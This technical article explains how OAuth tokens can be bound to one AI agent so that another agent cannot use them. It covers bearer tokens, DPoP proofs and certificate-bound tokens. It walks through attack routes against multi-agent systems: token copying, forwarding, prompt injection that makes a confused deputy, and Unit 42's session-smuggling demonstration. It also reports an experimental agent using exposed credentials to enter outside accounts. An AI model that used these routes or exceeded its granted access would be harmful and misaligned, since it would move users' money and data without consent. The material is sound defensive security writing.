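# Agent-to-token binding: preventing one AI agent from using authority issued to another

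## What does it mean for a token to belong to one agent?

Agent-to-token binding is a security measure for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent that reads a company's invoices or pays its bills does so through servers that someone else runs, and those servers require a credential before they act. The credential is usually an access token, a short-lived string that records what its holder may do at a given server. Most access tokens work for whoever holds them, so an agent that obtains another agent's token also gains that agent's authority. Binding ties a token to one agent, so the server rejects it when anyone else presents it.

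Engineers faced this problem long before language models, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from web standards. But a single application may now contain several agents with different permissions that work on the same job and pass text to one another.

Suppose Alice, who runs the accounts at a small firm, asks an agent, O, to settle November's invoices. O is an orchestrator, which means it divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. Subagent R may only open and read invoices. Subagent P pays them using an access token, T, which the payments server will accept for ten minutes, for payments of up to 500 euros each. R has no token for the payments server.

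This is a sensible way to split the work. An article on delegation among agents from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes nearly the same arrangement, with a payer, a bookkeeping agent and a banking agent, where only the banking agent needs any authority at the bank. Giving each agent only the authority it needs follows the principle that security engineers call least privilege. The principle suits Alice's case well because R works on documents that outsiders wrote, which makes it the agent one would least want to have access to the money.

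### Who issues the token and who checks it

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. Authenticating an agent has two parts, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (an industry body for identity standards). The server has to verify that the agent software is what it claims to be and that a human logged in and meant to delegate these permissions. For T, that means verifying that P is making the request and that Alice agreed to the delegation.

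Most web services handle this with OAuth 2.0, which Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. Before OAuth, an application that wanted to act for a user typically asked for the user's password. Hardt lists what was wrong with that. The application had to store the password, it got far more access than it needed, and the user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others as well. Under OAuth the application receives a token instead. The framework has four roles:

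- The resource owner can grant access to something. Here that is Alice.
- The resource server holds the data or the tool and checks tokens before it acts. Here that is the payments server.
- The client is the registered application that asks for access. Here that is the firm's invoice assistant, the program inside which O, R and P all run.
- The authorization server, also called the issuer, authenticates the resource owner, obtains her approval and issues tokens. Here that is the firm's login server.

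The invoice assistant asks for authorization, normally by sending Alice to the login server. Alice logs in there and approves, and the assistant receives a grant, a credential that represents her approval. The assistant then authenticates itself to the login server and exchanges the grant for an access token. It sends this token with every request to the payments server, which checks the token before serving the request. Alice's password never leaves the login server.

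South treats an agent that calls outside services as an OAuth client. This works for a single agent, but Alice's case is harder because one client contains three agents. Hardt anticipated clients made of several components with different security needs, such as an application with one part on a server and another in the browser. He recommends that developers register each component as a separate client if the authorization server has no better way to handle them. A developer who followed this recommendation could register P separately, but it isn't a requirement, and a developer who thinks of the invoice assistant as one program will probably register it as one client.

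### What is in the token

Hardt left the format of the token open. It can be a meaningless reference that the server looks up, or it can carry the authorization inside it. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised a common version of the self-contained kind: a short list of named fields, which the issuer signs. Decoded, T might contain this:

| Field | Value in T | What it records |
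|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | the firm's login server | who issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | alice | the user for whom the token speaks |
| `aud` (audience) | the payments server | the server that should accept it |
| `client_id` (client) | invoice-assistant | the registered application that received it |
| `scope` | create payments | the permitted operations |
| `authorization_details` | at most 500 euros per payment | finer limits on those operations |
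| `iat` (issued at) | 10:00:00 | the start of its life |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:10:00 | the end of its life |
| `jti` (token identifier) | a random string | which token this is |

Bertocci requires all of these except the scope, which should appear if the client asked for one, and the finer limits, which come from a later extension, the IETF's *Rich Authorization Requests* (2023). A scope is just a list of words, which is enough to describe read access to somebody's profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. The extension therefore lets the client describe the request as structured data, which could also include P's ceiling of 500 euros.

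When T arrives, the payments server runs the checks that Bertocci specifies. It confirms that the string is an access token and not some other signed object, that the issuer is the one it expects, that the audience includes its own identifier, that the signature verifies with the issuer's keys, and that the token has not expired. A valid signature proves that the login server wrote these fields and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show how the token reached the payments server or who held it on the way, because an exact copy of T has the same signature.

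So T passes every check on the list if P sends it, and it passes every check if R does.

### Bearer tokens

A bearer token is one that a server accepts from anyone who presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the companion to the main standard, defines it as a token that any party in possession of it can use in every way that any other party in possession can, without having to prove that it holds a cryptographic key. The client puts the word "Bearer" and then the token in a header of its web request, and the server receives no other proof that the client is entitled to use the token.

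Bearer tokens are attractive because a developer can use one with a single line of code. But their security depends entirely on keeping the string away from the wrong parties, which Jones and Hardt call the primary consideration for anyone who uses one. Most of their advice follows from this. Clients must encrypt every connection. They should also keep tokens out of page addresses, because browsers and servers record addresses in their histories and logs. Issuers should restrict each token to its intended servers and make it expire within an hour.

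T's ten-minute lifetime is well inside that hour, and it makes a copy of T found in a log the next morning useless. It helps much less against a neighbouring agent, because R runs at the same time as P, inside the same application. T also limits the size of each payment but not the number, so a program that made one payment a second for the whole ten minutes could send 600 payments, or 300,000 euros.

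### Four ties

A token can be tied separately to a user, a server, a task and an agent, so "T belongs to P" is not a single fact about T. T has the first three ties to some degree, but it is not tied to an agent at all.

The subject field ties T to Alice. The payments server relies on the login server to have authenticated her, and uses the field to determine whose money to move. If the token identifies only Alice, every payment looks as though she made it herself. South calls this impersonation and argues that agents should instead work by delegation, acting for Alice under their own identities, so that the server can identify both her and the agent.

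The audience field ties T to the payments server. This counters what Jones and Hardt call token redirect, in which an attacker uses a token meant for one server at another. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the IETF's current security advice for OAuth, recommends restricting each token to one server where possible and requires every server to check the restriction on every request. If R obtained T and tried it at the firm's document archive, the archive would reject it, but R has no reason to try it there because the money is at the payments server.

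The token is tied more loosely to the task. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a token permit only certain actions on certain resources, and the server has to compare each request with the token. But the server can check only what the token's fields specify, and no field in T mentions November or invoices, so a payment of 480 euros to a company that never billed Alice satisfies T. The login server could issue a stricter token that lists the payee and exact amount of one invoice, but it would then need to issue a new token for each bill. The O'Reilly author wants to write the purpose into the authorization, so that permission to read a report and summarise it for the finance chief would differ from permission to read the same report and send figures to an outside charting service, even though the agent and the data are the same. That seems right as a goal, but it is less clear how a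 server could enforce it, since a server receives the request and not the reason for it.

The remaining tie is to the agent that may present the token, and T lacks it. The client field comes closest, but it covers the whole invoice assistant, including R.

This tie also needs a different sort of check from the others. The payments server checks the audience by comparing the token with its own name, and the task by comparing the token with the request. For the user, it trusts the issuer's signature. It has everything it needs for these checks once it has read the request, but to check the agent it needs evidence about the party presenting the token. The token can't supply that evidence, because anyone who has copied the token has copied everything in it.

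### A name in the token is not a binding

Naming an agent in a token does not by itself stop another agent from using it. Suppose the login server writes "agent: P" into T and signs it along with the rest. If R obtains a copy and sends it to the payments server, the server verifies the signature, reads that the token is for P, and pays. The only difference is that the log now shows P making a payment that R made, which may be worse for anyone investigating the payment than a log with no name at all.

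A token is bound to P only if the server checks, on each request, that the presenter is P. A boarding pass works the same way. It has the passenger's name printed on it, but if nobody at the gate compares that name with a passport, anyone who picks up the pass can use it.

Hardt acknowledges that his standard gives the resource server no way to ensure that the client presenting a token is the one that received it from the issuer. Sending the client identifier along with the token would not help, because the identifier is not secret and Hardt forbids authorization servers to accept it on its own as proof of identity. Registering P as a separate client therefore puts P's own name in the token but does not stop R from presenting it.

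Someone also has to control who gets which name. When a token involves no human user, the issuer may put the application's own identifier in the subject field. Bertocci warns that if applications can choose their identifiers freely, a malicious one may pick the identifier of a powerful user. A server that identifies callers by the subject field will then mistake the application for that user, even though every field is authentic and the signature is valid.

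OAuth ties refresh tokens to a client in a way that it does not tie T. A refresh token is a longer-lived string that a client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The authorization server must record which client received each refresh token and, whenever it can authenticate the client presenting one, check that it is the same client. It can authenticate many clients because they log in with their own credentials. Under the plain bearer arrangement, the payments server has no such login and relies on the access token alone.

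To bind T, then, the payments server has to require something from the presenter that R cannot copy out of the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, also called bound tokens, which the recipient accepts only from a sender that demonstrates knowledge of a certain secret. In practice, the sender does this by proof of possession, freshly demonstrating that it holds a particular private key. They say that servers should do this, which in internet standards is weaker than a requirement, so a server that accepts T from anyone is still within the rules thirteen years after the bearer standard.

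*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It classes an OAuth token as "delegated" identity, which records what an entity may do for a principal, and separates this from what the entity is. A principal is a person, agent or service to which a system can attribute requests and grant authority. T records what Alice allowed, but it doesn't reliably show who is using the permission.

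### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Suppose the payments server accepted T only from P. R could then do nothing with a copy of T, but it could still cause a payment by getting P to make one. "The Confused Deputy" (1988) describes this problem in a compiler.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler that the company kept in a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output. The company also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file in SYSX. Ordinary users were not supposed to write to that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

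SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to the file, and the operating system granted it because the compiler had its license. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy then tries to find the mistake by considering what the compiler should have refused to do. Refusing to write to other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers could not have written a rule against writing to SYSX, because that name did not exist yet, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. Checking for the name BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and the staff would have had to revise the compiler every time they added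 another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers finished it and became wrong when the staff later granted the license. To notice this, the staff would have had to recheck every place in the compiler that wrote to a file.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. Its license let it write the statistics, and the permissions of the customer who ran it let it write the debugging output. The compiler's code distinguished between the two jobs, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each, and the operating system allowed anything that either authority permitted. Tymshare's engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. With that change, a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would have failed, as it should. But they soon had programs that needed more than two authorities,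 and permissions that had nothing to do with files. Hardy concluded that the system should have used capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it, so that a customer could hand over only a file that the customer could already write to. People still disagree about whether agents need the same remedy.

The paper's title has become the name of the problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for a party that lacks that authority. The customer never had or copied the home files license and never pretended to be the compiler. If the operating system had demanded proof of the compiler's identity, the compiler would have passed, and the billing records would still have been lost.

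In Alice's case, R corresponds to the customer, P to the compiler, and T to the license. P takes its instructions from O but relies on R's report about the invoices to know whom to pay and how much. If anything, P is easier to mislead than the compiler, because it reads text and decides what to do about it, while the compiler only used the customer's input as a file name.

R is only allowed to read, but it could move Alice's money in two ways. It could obtain T and present it, or it could get P to present T for a payment that Alice never wanted. The payments server would currently accept T in both cases.

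## How does one agent come to use authority issued to another?

R could present T, or get P to present it, by several routes, and checking the presenter catches only some of them. R might do this without being malicious, by following an instruction that a supplier hid in an invoice (prompt injection) or by finding a working credential and using it to finish its job. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, during a test of its hacking ability, had found publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter four accounts on four outside services, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*.

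### Copying the token

T is a string of text, so it can spread through the text that agents routinely pass around. P attaches T to every request, so a log that records P's requests in full also records T. If a payment fails, P may paste the whole request into its report to O, and O may forward the report to R with a question about the invoice. T may also be saved in a memory store, where agents keep notes for later. R only has to read one of these places before the ten minutes run out.

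Agents put credentials into text even when nobody is attacking them. The security company NordLayer found a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file but read the whole file, including production passwords and a token for a personnel system. It sent the contents to an outside AI service in each of 10 sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. People can also deliberately get agents to reveal credentials. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes a test in which researchers at Okta, a company that sells identity software, got an agent called OpenClaw to post an OAuth token into a chat. At METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, an attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal its API key, a long-lived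 string that works much like a bearer token. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed model credits worth about $600,000 by METR's estimate, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

Many credentials are publicly exposed. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, an article by the identity software vendor ZITADEL, cites 2025 figures from GitGuardian, which scans for leaked credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools, and 2,117 of them still worked.

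The payments server can't tell R's copy of T from the original. If the login server had bound T to a key that only P holds, R's request would fail because R couldn't prove it had the key, and the firm would learn from the failed attempt that somebody has a copy of T. The key is harder to copy than the token because it never has to leave the place where P does its signing.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

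In August 2025 an intruder did this to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

According to the security firm Mandiant's reconstruction in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access between March and June 2025 to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. The intruder then entered the Amazon cloud environment where Drift ran and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), a Google advisory, reports that the intruder used the tokens against Salesforce from at least 8 to 18 August, exported large volumes of data and searched it for further credentials such as cloud keys and passwords.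 On 9 August the intruder also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Okta later made the stronger claim that attackers had compromised the applications of more than 700 entities.

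The thief was a person or group, not another agent, but R would use a copied token in the same way. Salesforce received valid tokens and served the requests. The requests came from unfamiliar network addresses, some belonging to the anonymising network Tor, which was evidence that Drift hadn't sent them. Drift had a published list of its addresses, and Salesloft told customers to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect.

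Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that an intruder tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce instance and failed because Okta had already restricted the IP addresses that could connect. Many companies don't set these restrictions because the work is manual and requires input from every vendor involved, CyberScoop reported after speaking to Okta's security chief.

An address restriction is a crude presenter check, and it worked here. It would not protect Alice, because R and P run in the same application and send requests from the same address. An outside attacker can also get around it. Biometric Update describes a case in which Mandiant watched an attacker run a group of agents from inside the victim's cloud, so their requests came from legitimate addresses.

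Okta, which sells token binding, argues that tokens bound to Drift's key would have been useless on the intruder's machines. That is correct for someone who has only the tokens, but this intruder was inside Drift's environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) describes customers as having extended their trust into Salesloft's cloud, because the tokens were stored there. According to Mandiant's summary, the intruder also took secrets from environment variables, which are settings where applications often keep their keys. If Drift had kept a signing key there, the intruder would probably have taken it too and could then have used the tokens despite the binding.

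Drift could instead have kept the key in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. The intruder would then have had to sign every request through Drift's environment, which is slower, easier to notice, and possible only while the access lasted. So binding would have helped a good deal if the key was well protected, but hardly at all otherwise. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), which followed a similar theft from another software company that October, makes a more modest claim than Okta's first. It says that such controls make attacks more expensive and give defenders more time.

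### Forwarding the token

In Alice's arrangement, only P receives T. A developer in a hurry might instead have O obtain one token for both reading invoices and making payments, and pass it to each subagent with its task. O would then have given R the authority to make payments.

The token's format makes this tempting. *CAPMAS* (2026), a preprint on delegation between agents, points out that O can't edit a signed token, so delegating one means passing on the whole thing. O can ask the login server for a narrower token, but someone has to write the code for that.

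Tool servers forward tokens as well. P might send its token to a tool server that passes it on to the payments server, and then the tool server also has a working copy. Ordinary web services have forwarded tokens blindly for years, as ZITADEL notes, but developers used to set the recipient in a configuration file. With agents, a model may choose the recipient at runtime, based on a description it has just read.

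For *Delegation Without Trust*, a preprint from the security vendor VotalAI, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small agent system that forwards tokens in this way. A primary agent received one broad bearer token and passed it unchanged to its subagents and tools. They assumed that an attacker controlled everything the language model wrote, and ran 2,000 randomised delegations in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. When VotalAI's own broker issued a separate token for each subtask, the subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions.

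Both numbers follow more or less from the design, since a subagent holding a token that permits everything can take any action. They show how bad forwarding can be, but not how common it is. The improvement comes from narrowing the tokens. If the broker had given the subagent a broad token bound to its own key, the subagent could still have reached all 8,100 actions. As for how often forwarding might occur, Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them limits what a subagent may do unless the developer adds the limits. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

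If agent O forwards a bearer token to agent R, the server that receives R's request can't tell that the token was forwarded. If the login server had bound the token to O's key, R's request would fail because R doesn't have the key. But requests from a subagent that O meant to authorise would fail for the same reason. A developer who runs into that error may fix it by giving every subagent a copy of O's key, after which the server will accept any of them as O.

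### Reading the same store

O, R and P run inside one program, which may keep all its credentials together, for instance in environment variables or a table in memory. When an agent calls a server, the program looks up a token by the server's name and attaches it. If the program doesn't check which agent is calling, it will attach T when R calls the payments server, so R can use T without reading it.

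Binding T to a key changes little here, because the key is in the same program and the code that signs P's requests will also sign R's. The payments server then receives a valid token with valid proof. Dantuluri and Sundi found a version of this limit when they attacked their own broker. The broker blocked stolen tokens, but a stolen token worked once they let the attacker also present the victim's identity. To stop R, the firm would have to give R and P separate identities and keep P's key where R can't use it.

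Agents that run separately can also share a store by accident. In April 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for building and running agents. AgentCore's starter toolkit generated a permission policy that covered every memory store in the customer's account, so an agent with that policy could read every other agent's memories. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* adds that such an agent could tamper with those memories. It also reports Amazon's response that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system".

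The exposed memories held conversations, which may have included tokens. An agent without access to the key could not have used a bound token from one of these memories, so binding gives more protection when agents share a memory than when they share a process.

With write access to P's configuration, R could instead change P's settings and have P make the payment, without needing T. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) summarises work by Johann Rehberger in which one coding assistant could rewrite the configuration of another that shared its project.

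### Using another agent's name

R might put P's name on its request to the payments server. Proof of possession stops this, because R can't sign with P's key.

The check fails if the false claim was made earlier, at registration. Some authorization servers let applications register themselves over the network. ZITADEL warns that if nobody verifies who is registering, an attacker can register a client that looks as legitimate as the real one. Suppose R registers as "Payments agent" using a key it generated, and Alice approves the request, believing it comes from P. The login server issues a token and binds it to R's key. R presents the token and proves that it holds the key, and the payments server pays. The cryptography worked correctly, but it established only that the agent presenting the token was the one that had registered.

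R could also deceive another agent. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to send each other tasks, each agent describes itself in a document called an agent card. Unit 42 lists cards that imitate a legitimate agent's name or skills among the threats to A2A. If R persuades P that it is O and orders a payment, the payments server receives a real request from P and cannot detect the deception, so P would have to check who sent the order. A2A specifies how an agent advertises the kinds of credential it accepts but, according to ZITADEL, leaves developers to verify callers and decide what each may request.

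### Inheriting consent

Alice meant to approve payments by P, but the login server recorded her approval under the invoice assistant, the registered client. When R later asks for a payments token under the same registration, the server may find that approval and issue the token without asking Alice again. A gateway that manages connections for many agents can repeat the mistake for all of them.

In this case, R obtains a new, valid token through the normal procedure and presents it to the payments server. R would pass the presenter check even if the login server bound the token to R's key. The error is in issuing the token to R. Otsuka and colleagues describe the condition that would prevent it: an agent shouldn't be able to act at a service merely because the user already has a relationship with that service, and the service must verify the agent independently. For Alice, this would require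 a consent record that names P and a login server that can distinguish P from R.

People sometimes manually give an agent authority that was issued to someone else. An employee who wants to get an agent working quickly might paste a personal access token into its settings, which gives the agent all the access that token carries. The logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's. If a colleague copies the settings to set up a second agent, that agent gets the same access, even though nobody decided it should.

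### Persuading the holder

R can write a report that leads P to pay, without taking T. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a very similar case. A user authorises an orchestrator only to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without preserving the read-only restriction, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller, but it cannot tell that the request came from an email.

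This is the confused deputy problem again, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as one of two authorisation failures that stand out in multi-agent systems.

In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it called agent session smuggling. The researchers set up a financial assistant with a tool for buying shares and a malicious research assistant that communicated with it over A2A. When a user asked the financial assistant for market news, it delegated the question to the research assistant. A2A conversations can run to many messages, which let the research assistant slip in its own requests before returning the news. In one test, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the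 user only the news summary.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use. It attributes the result to the trust that agents place in one another, not to a flaw in A2A itself.

In Unit 42's report, the financial assistant itself calls the tool for buying shares, and nothing indicates that the research assistant ever had access to it. Some later accounts misdescribe the purchase. Kolhe, who works at Okta, writes that the research agent "inherited access" to the tool, though Kolhe's own list of the steps also has the financial assistant making the trade. If the research agent had inherited access, the purchase would be a case of authority passed on too freely, and a narrower or bound token might have prevented it.

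Binding would not have changed the outcome, because the financial assistant was entitled to present its credential and would have passed any presenter check. Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards against spoofing but acknowledges that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. It considers the most effective defence to be human approval of sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence.

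### Which routes binding can close

The table covers the case where the login server binds each token to a key and the payments server requires proof, with every request, that the sender holds that key.

| Route | Binding can stop it | Only if identities are separate | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| R copies T from a log, memory or message | Yes, unless R can also obtain or use P's key | | |
| O or a tool server forwards a token to R | Yes, unless the key goes with it | | |
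| R and P read the same store | | The firm must keep P's key out of R's reach | |
| R puts P's name on a request to the server | Yes, because R can't sign with P's key | | |
| R registers under P's name | | | R proves possession of its own key |
| R tells P that it is O | | | P makes the request, so P has to check the sender |
| R inherits consent meant for P | | The login server must record consent for each agent | |
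| R persuades P to pay | | | P presents its own token |

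## How can a server tell which agent is presenting a token?

A server can recognise P by having it sign something with a private key that no other agent holds. P generates a key pair, keeps the private key to itself, and can give the public key to anyone. Anyone with the public key can check P's signatures but can't make them. If the login server records P's public key in T, the payments server can ask for a fresh signature with every request and check it against that key.

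Internet standards give an agent two ways to prove, using its private key, that a token was issued to it. The agent can put a signature in its web request, or it can sign while setting up the encrypted connection. Both methods depend on no other agent being able to use that key, which is hard to arrange when several agents run in one program.

### How P gets a bound token

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardised the first way for the IETF. P gets its token in four steps:

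1. P generates a key pair.
2. P asks the login server for a token and attaches a DPoP proof, which is a short signed object. The proof contains P's public key and some details of the request, and P signs it with the private key.
3. The login server verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. This shows that P has the matching private key.
4. The login server computes a thumbprint of the public key, a short string that no other key will feasibly share. It writes the thumbprint into T, signs T and returns it with the type "DPoP" instead of "Bearer".

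Decoded, and with the names and times simplified, T now looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payments-server",
  "client_id": "invoice-assistant",
  "scope": "create-payments",
  "authorization_details": "at most 500 euros per payment",
  "iat": "10:00:00",
  "exp": "10:10:00",
  "jti": "t-81f3",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "pX4k..." }
}
```

Only the last field is new. The name `cnf` is short for confirmation, and `jkt` holds the thumbprint of P's key. The login server's signature covers this field too, so R can't replace P's thumbprint with its own.

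The login server binds T to whatever key arrives with the token request. After Alice approves, her browser carries a short code back to the invoice assistant, which exchanges the code for T. If R captures the code, it could try to exchange it first, using its own key. The assistant can prevent this by sending the thumbprint of P's key before Alice logs in, and the login server will then issue a token only to that key. Fett and colleagues made this step optional.

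Refresh tokens leave a wider gap. The login server binds a refresh token to the DPoP key only if the client has no login of its own. The invoice assistant probably has a login, so its refresh tokens are tied to it, as in ordinary OAuth. Fett and colleagues prefer this because the client can change its keys without losing its refresh tokens. But any part of the assistant that can use both the login and the refresh token can also request a new access token under a different key. R could get a valid payments token this way, bound to R's own key.

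### How P uses it

Suppose P pays a bill of 480 euros at 10:03:20. It sends T, the payment details and a new DPoP proof with these fields:

| Field | Value in P's proof | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | dpop+jwt | prevents other signed objects from passing as a proof |
| `alg` | ES256 | names the signature method |
| `jwk` | P's public key | lets the server check the signature |
| `jti` | a random string | identifies this proof |
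| `htm` | POST | limits the proof to one kind of web request |
| `htu` | the payments server's address for new payments | limits the proof to one destination |
| `iat` | 10:03:20 | records when P made the proof |
| `ath` | a hash of T | ties the proof to one token |

A hash is a short value computed from a longer piece of data. This hash matters if P uses the same key for several tokens. Suppose P also held a token for the account of Alice's colleague Bob. Without the hash, somebody who captured the proof for Alice's payment could attach it to Bob's token and charge Bob.

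The payments server checks T as before and then runs twelve checks on the proof. Most concern the proof's format or compare its fields with the request. R will have trouble with two of them: the signature must verify with the public key in the proof, and that key must match the thumbprint in T.

### R tries its copy of T

At 10:04, R finds T in an error report and tries to pay with it.

R first sends T as an ordinary bearer token. The payments server reads the `cnf` field and rejects T, because a server that supports DPoP must reject a bound token sent this way.

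R then generates its own key pair and makes a proof with the correct method, address and time. It can also include the hash of T because it has T. The signature is valid because the proof contains R's own public key. But the thumbprint of that key is `r9Tz...`, and the thumbprint in T is `pX4k...`, so the server rejects the request with status 401, the error `invalid_token` and the explanation "Invalid DPoP key binding".

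R could also put P's public key in the proof, since public keys aren't secret. The thumbprints would then match, but R would have signed with the wrong private key and the signature check would fail.

This assumes that the payments server supports DPoP. Fett and colleagues expect that a server that supports only bearer tokens would ignore the `cnf` field and accept T from anyone. They point out that this makes upgrades easier, because a firm can update its servers one at a time. But Alice's firm could also switch on DPoP at the login server, see thumbprints in all its tokens, and still have no protection at the payments server.

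### Copying the proof as well

An error report that contains P's whole request contains the proof too. R can't make a new proof, but it could resend this one with T.

Servers must accept a proof only for a limited time after its creation, preferably seconds or minutes. They can also record each proof's identifier and refuse a proof they have already received. Fett and colleagues call this very strong protection when a server enforces it strictly, but don't require it. A service may run on many machines that share one address and have no common record of the proofs they receive.

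A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its contents, so R could attach a copied proof to a payment of 500 euros to somebody else, and every field would still match. Fett and colleagues left the contents out to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from altering a request on its way. This doesn't help when R sends its own request over its own connection. A proof leaked in an error report is particularly dangerous because P's request may have failed before it reached the payments server. In that case, the server never recorded the proof's identifier, and R would be the first to use it.

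A program that can use P's key only briefly can also sign proofs with future times and save them for later. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. A proof then shows only that the sender has it, and the sender may have received it from someone else. To prevent this, a server can supply an unpredictable value, called a nonce, that the next proof must include. Without nonces, the hash of T still limits the saved proofs to at most ten minutes' worth, because nobody can sign a proof for a token that doesn't exist yet.

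The time limit and the hash of T are mandatory. Nonces, single-use identifiers and a hash of the contents are optional, but a payments server should probably use all three. The standard allows a deployment to add the hash of the contents to the proof.

### Certificates

The other way to bind T uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A normal TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the server presents a certificate containing its public key and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues), an older standard than DPoP, uses the client's half of this exchange as proof of possession.

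P connects to the login server with its certificate. The login server puts a hash of the certificate in T's `cnf` field, under the name `x5t#S256`. When P later connects to the payments server, it has to use the same certificate, and the payments server compares that certificate's hash with the one in T. P can issue the certificate to itself, because the payments server only needs evidence that P holds the key and doesn't check who vouches for P's name.

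If R connects with its own certificate and sends T, the hashes differ and the server returns the same 401 `invalid_token` error. If R presents a copy of P's certificate, it can't complete the handshake without P's private key.

Certificates protect against replay better than DPoP does. P proves possession of its private key during the handshake and sends no separate proof that R could find in a report. P's request also travels inside the connection that P authenticated, so R can't combine P's proof with a payment of its own. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that methods built on TLS can protect messages more strongly for this reason.

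DPoP works better with proxies. Many services place a load balancer or similar proxy in front of their servers, and the client's TLS connection ends there. A DPoP proof passes through with the rest of the request, but the handshake doesn't, so the proxy has to report which certificate it saw. Campbell and colleagues' standard doesn't specify how to send that report securely. If the payments server accepted such a report from any sender, R could claim to have presented P's certificate, which isn't secret.

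P signs once per connection with a certificate and once per request with DPoP. If P made a payment every second for the whole life of T and kept the connection open, it would sign once with a certificate and 600 times with DPoP. The certificate would save the server a similar number of checks. However, certificates take more work to administer. The payments server must decide whether to ask for one during the handshake, before it sees the token. Replacing P's certificate invalidates every token bound to the old one. Web browsers also tend to show people an intrusive certificate menu, which is one reason Fett and colleagues wrote DPoP.

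P is a program that repeatedly calls one known server, so certificates suit it well if the firm controls everything between the two. DPoP is easier if there are proxies the firm doesn't control.

### Tying the proof to one connection

*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed proof to certificate-bound tokens. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF that has no standing as a standard. The April 2026 version has an expiry date of 11 October. Engineers at JPMorgan Chase and three technology companies wrote it mainly with chains of AI agents in mind.

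When P and the payments server complete a handshake, both can derive from it a 32-byte value that is unique to that connection. P signs this value, together with a hash of T and the time, with the private key for its certificate. The payments server derives the value itself and checks that it matches the one P signed. P can reuse this proof for every request on that connection, and the server needs to check it only once. If R copies T and the proof and sends them over its own connection, the signature won't match R's certificate and the value won't match R's connection.

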